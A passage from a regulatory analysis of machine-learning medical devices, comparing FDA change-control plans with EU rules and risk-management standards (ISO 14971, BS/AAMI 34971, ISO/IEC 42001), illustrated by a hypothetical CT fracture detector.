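A manufacturer that can answer these questions well would already have much of the material for a PCCP. Many of them cite EN ISO 13485 or EN 62304, and the US quality system regulation has incorporated ISO 13485 since February 2026. But assessors do not ask for a list of future changes or for the results that would justify releasing them. The thresholds in question 7.2: 3 come closest, but they determine when the manufacturer should reassess benefit and risk, not when it may release a new version. A manufacturer could still include a plan in its technical documentation, but the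 questionnaire gives the notified body no procedure for approving it.

### A fracture detector and a new scanner

Suppose a company sells software that marks suspected fractures on CT images, and the FDA has authorised it with a PCCP that covers retraining for new scanner models. The plan requires the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity on the new scanner to be at least 90%. The interval is the range of true sensitivities reasonably compatible with the test result, and it narrows as the number of cases grows.

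The company uses the Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions. If the software finds a share *p* of *n* fractures, and *z* is 1.96, the limits are:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

| Fractures found | Sensitivity in the test | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 940 of 1,000 | 94.0% | 92.4–95.3% | Pass |
| 276 of 300 | 92.0% | 88.4–94.6% | Fail |
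| 920 of 1,000 | 92.0% | 90.2–93.5% | Pass |

The model in the second row fails although it found more than 90% of the fractures, because 300 cases are too few to rule out a true sensitivity below 90%. The same observed sensitivity passes with 1,000 cases, so the company has to choose the number of test cases before it sees the results.

Repeated attempts would also weaken the criterion, which is why the FDA's restriction on repeating a failed test matters. If the true sensitivity were exactly 90%, a single test would pass about 2.5% of the time, but at least one of ten independent tests would pass about 22% of the time.

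Sensitivity alone is not enough, because software that marked every image as showing a fracture would find them all. The plan therefore also needs a minimum specificity and a check that performance on the old scanners has not fallen. Suppose the model that found 940 of 1,000 fractures also meets these criteria.

In the US, the company can release this update without a new submission, so the FDA does not see the test results before release. The company documents the change in its quality system, updates the labelling, informs users as the plan requires and monitors the new version.

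In the EU, the company must first decide whether the change has to go to its notified body. Both the model and the specified inputs have changed, so a cautious company would ask the notified body. If the notified body considers the change significant, it will assess the evidence before release. Otherwise, the company can release the update under its own change procedures, perhaps as quickly as in the US. The company cannot be sure of the outcome when it begins retraining, and American and European hospitals may use different versions for some time.

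If the retrained model can also predict which patients will break a bone within a year, and the company wants to advertise this, it needs a new FDA submission because the PCCP covers detecting fractures, not predicting them. The FDA gives a similar example of a patient monitor that learns to predict instability as well as detect it. In the EU, the new claim changes the intended purpose, so the company needs a new assessment of whether the device is safe and works for that purpose. If the company instead lowered the limit from 90% to 88% so that the model would pass the test it had failed, this would change the PCCP and generally require a new FDA submission too.

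### Planned changes under the AI Act

Article 43(4) of the AI Act contains the nearest EU equivalent to a PCCP. It requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk AI system. However, changes to a system that continues to learn after release do not count as substantial if the manufacturer determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation for the initial assessment.

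MDCG 2025-6, a set of answers the MDCG wrote jointly with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board, applied this exception to medical devices (MDCG, 2025). It concluded that such a change should not count as a change to the certified device under section 4.10 of Annex IX to the MDR either. If notified bodies follow this interpretation, a manufacturer could get a plan approved once and then update its device within that plan. The interpretation is not binding, though, and section 4.10 contains no exception for planned changes.

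The scope is also less clear than in the US. Article 43(4) refers to systems that continue to learn, which would cover a self-updating fracture detector, the kind that notified bodies hesitate to certify. It is unclear whether the article also covers a detector that the manufacturer retrains and releases as a fixed version. The definition of a substantial modification may help that manufacturer, because it excludes changes foreseen in the initial conformity assessment.

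The two systems also differ on timing. The FDA accepts a PCCP with the original submission or with a later submission for a change, whereas Article 43(4) requires the manufacturer to determine the changes at the initial conformity assessment. A company that thinks of a plan later may therefore have to wait for a new assessment. MDCG also says the planned changes must be "clearly specified and adaptable to the device's evolving nature", but does not explain how a manufacturer should reconcile these two requirements.

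The exception will not help device manufacturers before August 2028, and the proposed revision of the MDR and IVDR could prevent it from applying to them directly. Manufacturers would then need the device regulations, or rules made under them, to provide for predetermined changes.

In 2025 MDCG considered the IMDRF's work on PCCPs the likely basis for more detailed EU guidance. The IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (N90), published in August 2026, has the same three parts as the FDA's guidance and the same five principles as the 2023 document. It covers all medical device software, with or without AI. N90 sets out a format for plans, but the IMDRF leaves each jurisdiction to decide whether to accept them and which changes they may cover, so N90 does not give European manufacturers a right to use one.

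### Approval in advance or a fresh review

A PCCP and a fresh review require much of the same evidence. Under a PCCP, FDA wants the manufacturer to generate the information it would otherwise have submitted and keep it in its quality system. An outside reviewer examines only the plan, and the manufacturer judges whether its own results meet it, whereas in a fresh review the outside reviewer examines the results before patients are exposed to the new version.

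When changes are approved in advance, the manufacturer commits to a test and a pass mark before it knows the results, so it cannot easily choose the most flattering measure afterwards. It also has less reason to keep a deteriorating model in use to avoid a slow or expensive new submission. IMDRF expects quicker access to improvements and fewer submissions, and suggests that manufacturers may make changes they had put off because of the cost.

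The main risk is that a plan misses something. A reviewer can judge whether 90% sensitivity is an adequate limit, but not whether a model that does not yet exist will fail on an unusual type of fracture. Medical practice may also change after the FDA authorises the criteria. Later submissions may not expose a mistake, because the FDA looks at changes made under a PCCP only to understand the current device and does not intend to re-examine whether they were adequate.

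Plans also add work at the start, because manufacturers have to prepare a larger submission and reviewers have to assess changes that may never happen, sometimes within the same statutory time limit. IMDRF suggests that a manufacturer can avoid delaying the launch by submitting the PCCP with its first change instead. This would suit the fracture detector if the company did not yet know which scanners its customers would buy.

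There is little evidence on how well the plans work in practice. FDA reports strong interest in PCCPs and says most of the submissions with a plan that it has reviewed were for machine learning devices, but it does not give the number or share of authorised devices that have one. Its examples are hypothetical, and the IMDRF describes benefits that plans "may" bring but does not measure them. A useful study would compare devices with and without a PCCP on how quickly manufacturers correct drift and how often they have to withdraw an update.

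The argument for approving a change in advance is still strong when a company extends a model to a new scanner, because it can define the change narrowly and test it on enough independent cases. The argument is much weaker for a model that updates itself continuously, since each new version may be in use before anyone has collected enough cases to test it. The notified bodies' caution about self-learning devices is therefore easier to justify than the lack of a procedure for planned retraining.

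## How the questionnaire uses BS/AAMI 34971 and relates to ISO/IEC 42001

Before a manufacturer releases a device or an update, it has to judge whether the remaining risk to patients is acceptable. In both the US and the EU, it normally does this under ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. BS/AAMI 34971 is a guide to applying ISO 14971 to machine learning, and the notified bodies cite it for most of their questions on collecting data. ISO/IEC 42001 is much broader and covers how any organisation manages AI. Neither version 1 of the questionnaire nor the IMDRF's N93 draft lists ISO/IEC 42001.

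### How ISO 14971 works

In ISO 14971, harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is one that exposes people to a hazard. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

The manufacturer starts with a plan that includes its own criteria for acceptable risk. The manufacturer then describes the intended use and foreseeable misuse, identifies the hazards and the events through which each could cause harm, and estimates the risks. Where a risk is too high, the manufacturer should first try a safer design, then a protective measure such as an alarm, and only then rely on warnings or training. It has to check that each measure works and creates no new risk, and then weigh the remaining, or residual, risk against the device's benefits. It can revise any of these decisions based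 on experience with the device in use.

### An under-represented patient group

Suppose the software that marks fractures on CT images was trained on very few scans of patients over 80. It finds 94.4% of fractures in younger patients but only 84% in the over-80s. Older patients account for 4% of the fractures in the test data, so overall sensitivity in the test is 94.0%. In the hospitals that buy the software, they account for 20% of fractures, and overall sensitivity is 92.3%. Neither average shows how badly the software performs for older patients.

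In ISO 14971's terms, the hazard is the wrong result, not the missing scans, which start the sequence of events. The hazardous situation arises when a doctor relies on that result and sends an 85-year-old home with a fracture. The harm occurs if the bone shifts and the patient needs surgery.

The company can estimate the risk by multiplying the probability of the hazardous situation by the probability that it leads to harm. The software misses 16% of fractures in older patients. If doctors notice three quarters of the missed fractures themselves, 4% remain undetected, and if a quarter of those lead to serious harm, the risk is 1% for each older patient with a fracture. The same calculation gives 0.35% for younger patients.

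If the company's limit is 0.6%, the software fails for the over-80s. But the average across all patients is 0.48%, which would pass, so the company has to estimate the risk for each group separately to find the problem.

The company collects more scans and retrains the model, which now finds 92% of fractures in older patients. This halves the risk to 0.5%. If doctors then trust the better software so much that they notice only half of its misses, the risk goes back up to 1%. The company therefore also needs evidence of how doctors use the results.

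The table shows where assessors ask about each step.

| Step and clause in ISO 14971 | Fracture software | Closest questions |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use (5.2) | Adults of all ages | 6.1.1: 2 |
| Characteristics related to safety (5.3) | Few scans of patients over 80 | 6.1.2: 4–6; 6.3.1: 14–15 |
| Hazards and hazardous situations (5.4) | Missed fracture, doctor relies on the result | 6.1.4: 3, 11 |
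| Estimation and evaluation (5.5, 6) | Risk of 1% against a limit of 0.6% | 6.1.2: 7 |
| Control (7) | More scans, retraining, usability test | 6.1.2: 7; 6.5.3: 2 |
| Overall residual risk (8) | Remaining risks weighed against benefit | 6.5.2: 11; 6.6: 2–3 |
| Production and after (10) | Ages of actual patients, missed fractures | 7.2: 3, 7 |

### What BS/AAMI 34971 adds

The British Standards Institution (BSI) and AAMI, an American association that writes standards for medical technology, developed the guide together. BSI's *Application of BS EN ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023) adds no requirements to ISO 14971 and does not change its process. It is meant to help manufacturers recognise risks they might overlook through inexperience with similar devices. One of its examples is a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background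 of the wolf pictures, which is the same fault as in a skin cancer model that recognises rulers instead of cancer.

The guide follows ISO 14971 clause by clause. Clause 5.3, on characteristics related to safety, takes up about six of the 15 pages of main text. An annex lists examples of machine learning hazards, the events through which they can cause harm, and possible controls. Other annexes cover staff qualifications and devices that act autonomously. The whole guide is advice, and BSI warns readers not to quote it "as if it were a specification or a code of practice".

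The American edition, AAMI TIR34971:2023, was published in March 2023, two months before the British one. According to AAMI (2023), the two differ only in spelling and formatting, and both are substantively the same as a report AAMI issued in 2022. The FDA recognised the 2022 report, under the number 13-124, in a notice in the Federal Register (2023) that applied from 2 August. Manufacturers may choose to declare conformity with a recognised document to support part of a submission. The notice does not mention the 2023 edition, but this matters little because the content is nearly identical. In December 2025 the FDA also recognised CR515, an AAMI report on cybersecurity for devices with machine learning.

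BSI's *How to tackle hazards in AI medical devices using BS AAMI 34971* (2023) explains that BSI and AAMI wanted their guide to become the basis of an international one. That successor, ISO/TS 24971-2, came out in June 2026. The European standards body CEN has adopted it, and BSI publishes it in Britain. BSI still listed the older guide as current that month.

The final draft, ISO's *Medical devices* (2025), moved much of the material. Clause 5.3 shrank to about a page, and new annexes explain bias and help manufacturers identify hazards. ISO also wanted manufacturers to set acceptance criteria when they develop the concept, rather than at the end of development. The 2023 guide describes systems that may change their outputs "with reduced or even without clinician oversight", whereas the draft allows a device to act without direct user action only under human oversight.

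The published specification, ISO's *Medical devices* (2026), does not apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI. Manufacturers of these devices still have to follow ISO 14971, but without the specification's guidance. The IMDRF's N93 draft partly fills this gap with advice on hallucination and third-party models, though it is not a guide to ISO 14971.

### Which questions cite the guide

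Team-NB and IG-NB cite BS/AAMI 34971 in 14 questions, all on data. It appears in 11 of the 16 questions on data collection and three of the eight on labelling. These questions refer only to clause 4.3, on staff competence, and parts of clause 5.3, not to the clauses on risk control or monitoring after release. The table of references in a future edition will probably need new clause references as well as a new title, because ISO has moved the material in clause 5.3.

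The notified bodies do not always cite the guide, even on subjects it covers. AAMI lists overtrust among the main risks in the guide, yet the usability question on blind trust cites only EN 62366-1. The questions on imbalanced data sets and biased models (6.1.2: 4–5) cite the MDR, the IVDR and EN ISO 14971, but not the guide to applying that standard to machine learning. A manufacturer that consulted 34971 only where the questionnaire mentions it would miss much of its useful guidance.

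The other five labelling questions have a slash in place of a reference, as do six of the 11 questions on evaluating models. Of the remaining five evaluation questions, three cite only a supplementary technical specification and two cite general reports on AI. No question in the evaluation chapter cites a law or a medical device standard, although this is where the manufacturer shows how well its model works.

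### Asking for more than the standards require

A question without a reference puts a small company at a disadvantage, because the company cannot buy a standard, work through it and know that it has done enough. Such a question also leaves more to the individual assessor's judgement. One assessor may accept two labellers for each image, while another may want three and a specialist to settle disagreements.

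But an assessor who asks only about what a standard already covers will judge AI poorly. Wrong labels can cause a model to learn wrong answers, and wrong labels in the test data can then cause those answers to be counted as correct. Nobody could responsibly certify the fracture software without asking who decided which scans show a fracture.

The questions often have a legal basis even when the notified bodies do not name one. For example, the state-of-the-art requirement in section 17.2 of Annex I to the MDR extends to verification and validation, and a company that cannot explain its labels will struggle to meet it. Some of the slashes also look like oversights. The questionnaire cites nothing for the question on the number, training and competence of labellers, but cites clause 4.3 of the guide for the next question, on how the manufacturer checks that competence. Clause 6.2 of EN ISO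 13485, on staff competence, would have suited both.

Other questions are harder to connect to the law. For example, assessors ask whether the manufacturer considers creating artificial data that strongly activate the model (6.4.3: 11). Such data can reveal what the model responds to, but a device may be safe without this technique. In the last four questions of that chapter, assessors ask only whether the manufacturer "considers" a technique, so a reasoned decision against using it should be an adequate answer.

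A notified body can fairly ask such questions to obtain information, but it has weak grounds for refusing a certificate over them unless it can name the MDR or IVDR requirement that the device fails to meet.

BS/AAMI 34971 is British and American guidance and gives no presumption of conformity, even when the questionnaire cites it. The European Commission's *CEN-CENELEC Technical Committees / Bodies for healthcare standards, and their harmonised standards* (2024) lists EN ISO 13485 and EN ISO 14971 among the standards for the MDR and IVDR, and these do give a presumption of conformity because they are harmonised. Replacing BS/AAMI 34971 with ISO/TS 24971-2 would not automatically give that presumption either, but assessors in the EU could at least cite a document that CEN has adopted.

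### The gap between two kinds of risk

Assessors ask in question 8 of chapter 6.2.4 whether the manufacturer has "identified and evaluated the gaps between ISO/IEC 23894 and EN ISO 14971" for its device. ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance on managing AI risks in any organisation. Team-NB and IG-NB don't explain the question, which they place in the chapter on security, and they leave ISO/IEC 23894 out of their reference list.

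The main gap is in the definition of "risk". ISO/IEC 23894 takes its definition from general risk management: the effect of uncertainty on objectives. Those objectives may include profit, reputation or fairness, and the effect may be good. ISO 14971 defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. ISO's 2025 draft on machine learning contrasts the two definitions and describes the first as useful for business risk.

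Under ISO/IEC 23894, a scandal over missed fractures is a business risk for the maker of the fracture software, whereas under ISO 14971 the risk is the injury to the patient. A table that ranks the scandal by its likely cost would not help an assessor who wants to know how often patients come to harm. Conversely, if a model reveals a patient's identity without injuring anyone, the leak clearly threatens an organisation's privacy objectives but does not fit easily into ISO 14971's definition of harm.

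A manufacturer could sensibly answer by going through the sources of risk in ISO/IEC 23894, such as a lack of transparency or a high degree of automation, and showing where the device's risk file deals with each. If a source does not apply, the manufacturer should explain why. This could reveal something the risk file had missed. The manufacturer does not need to replace ISO 14971 or keep two sets of risk scores.

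### ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO 13485

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management system standard, so it covers how an organisation runs its processes rather than the properties of a product. It follows the plan-do-check-act cycle. A company sets objectives for its AI and assesses the risks, implements its processes, checks them through monitoring and internal audits, corrects what has gone wrong, and then repeats the cycle.

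The company must also assess how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society. For the fracture software, this should include whether older patients would receive worse care than younger ones. That difference might not show up in an average risk of 0.48%, so the impact assessment may reveal a problem that a careless ISO 14971 analysis would miss.

Annex A contains 38 controls under nine objectives, covering subjects such as responsibilities, data quality and origin, the AI life cycle, information for users, and suppliers. The company compares its measures with this list and writes a statement of applicability to explain which controls it uses and which it leaves out. An independent certification body can then audit the system and issue a certificate for the part of the organisation the company has chosen to include.

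ISO 13485 is also a management system standard, but for companies that make medical devices. It covers design, purchasing, production, complaints and corrective action, but has no rules specific to AI.

| | ISO 13485:2016 | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Quality management for medical devices | Management of AI in any organisation |
| Content specific to AI | None | Impact assessment and 38 controls |
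| Status under the MDR and IVDR | Harmonised | Not harmonised |
| US quality regulation | Incorporated since February 2026 | Not incorporated |
| Joint questionnaire, version 1 | Cited throughout | Not listed |

The US quality regulation incorporates ISO 13485, which makes the standard's requirements legally binding on companies that sell devices in the US. The regulation also adds some requirements of its own, for example on records and labelling. The FDA does not require an ISO 13485 certificate and still carries out its own inspections. In the EU, manufacturers commonly use ISO 13485 to meet the MDR's requirements for a quality management system.

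### What a certificate can show

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence that an outside auditor found a working system for managing AI within the stated scope. It can support answers to the questions on AI skills, responsibilities, data records and outsourced work. Supporters of certification can also argue that it helps hospitals and business customers, who may want some assurance about AI but cannot inspect a company's technical documentation.

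ISO/IEC 42001 certification may be most useful for a supplier that does not make medical devices. A company that builds its device around another firm's language model has to evaluate that firm, which may have no ISO 13485 system. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would at least show that the supplier has procedures for its AI, if it covers the team responsible for the model.

The certificate cannot show that the device is safe. The auditor may confirm that the company has a procedure for checking data quality and has followed it in a sample of projects, without judging whether 84% sensitivity in patients over 80 is acceptable. The sample may not include the fracture software, so a notified body still has to examine the test results, the clinical evidence and the risk file.

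Sceptics also have reason to worry about duplication, because ISO 13485 and ISO/IEC 42001 both require document control, training, internal audits and management reviews. A small company that runs two separate systems may just produce more paperwork. It would usually do better to add useful controls from ISO/IEC 42001 to its existing ISO 13485 system, and pay for a second certificate only if customers ask for one.

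### New standards for the AI Act

Europe's standards bodies are writing a separate standard, prEN 18286, for the AI Act's quality management requirements instead of relying on ISO/IEC 42001. They released a draft for public comment in October 2025. ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation set its own objectives, so it does not fit well with the Act, which regulates particular AI systems and the harm they may cause. Article 17 allows device manufacturers to include the Act's requirements in their existing quality system, which again favours extending ISO 13485.

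Like ISO 14971, the EU AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. But the Act's risk management rules also cover fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. For a European manufacturer, this difference may matter more than the one between ISO 14971 and ISO/IEC 23894, which assessors ask about now.

Work on standards for the Act has been slow. *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to speed it up. Taylor Wessing expect the success of a single route for medical AI under the revised device regulations to depend partly on whether the necessary harmonised standards are ready before 2 August 2028.
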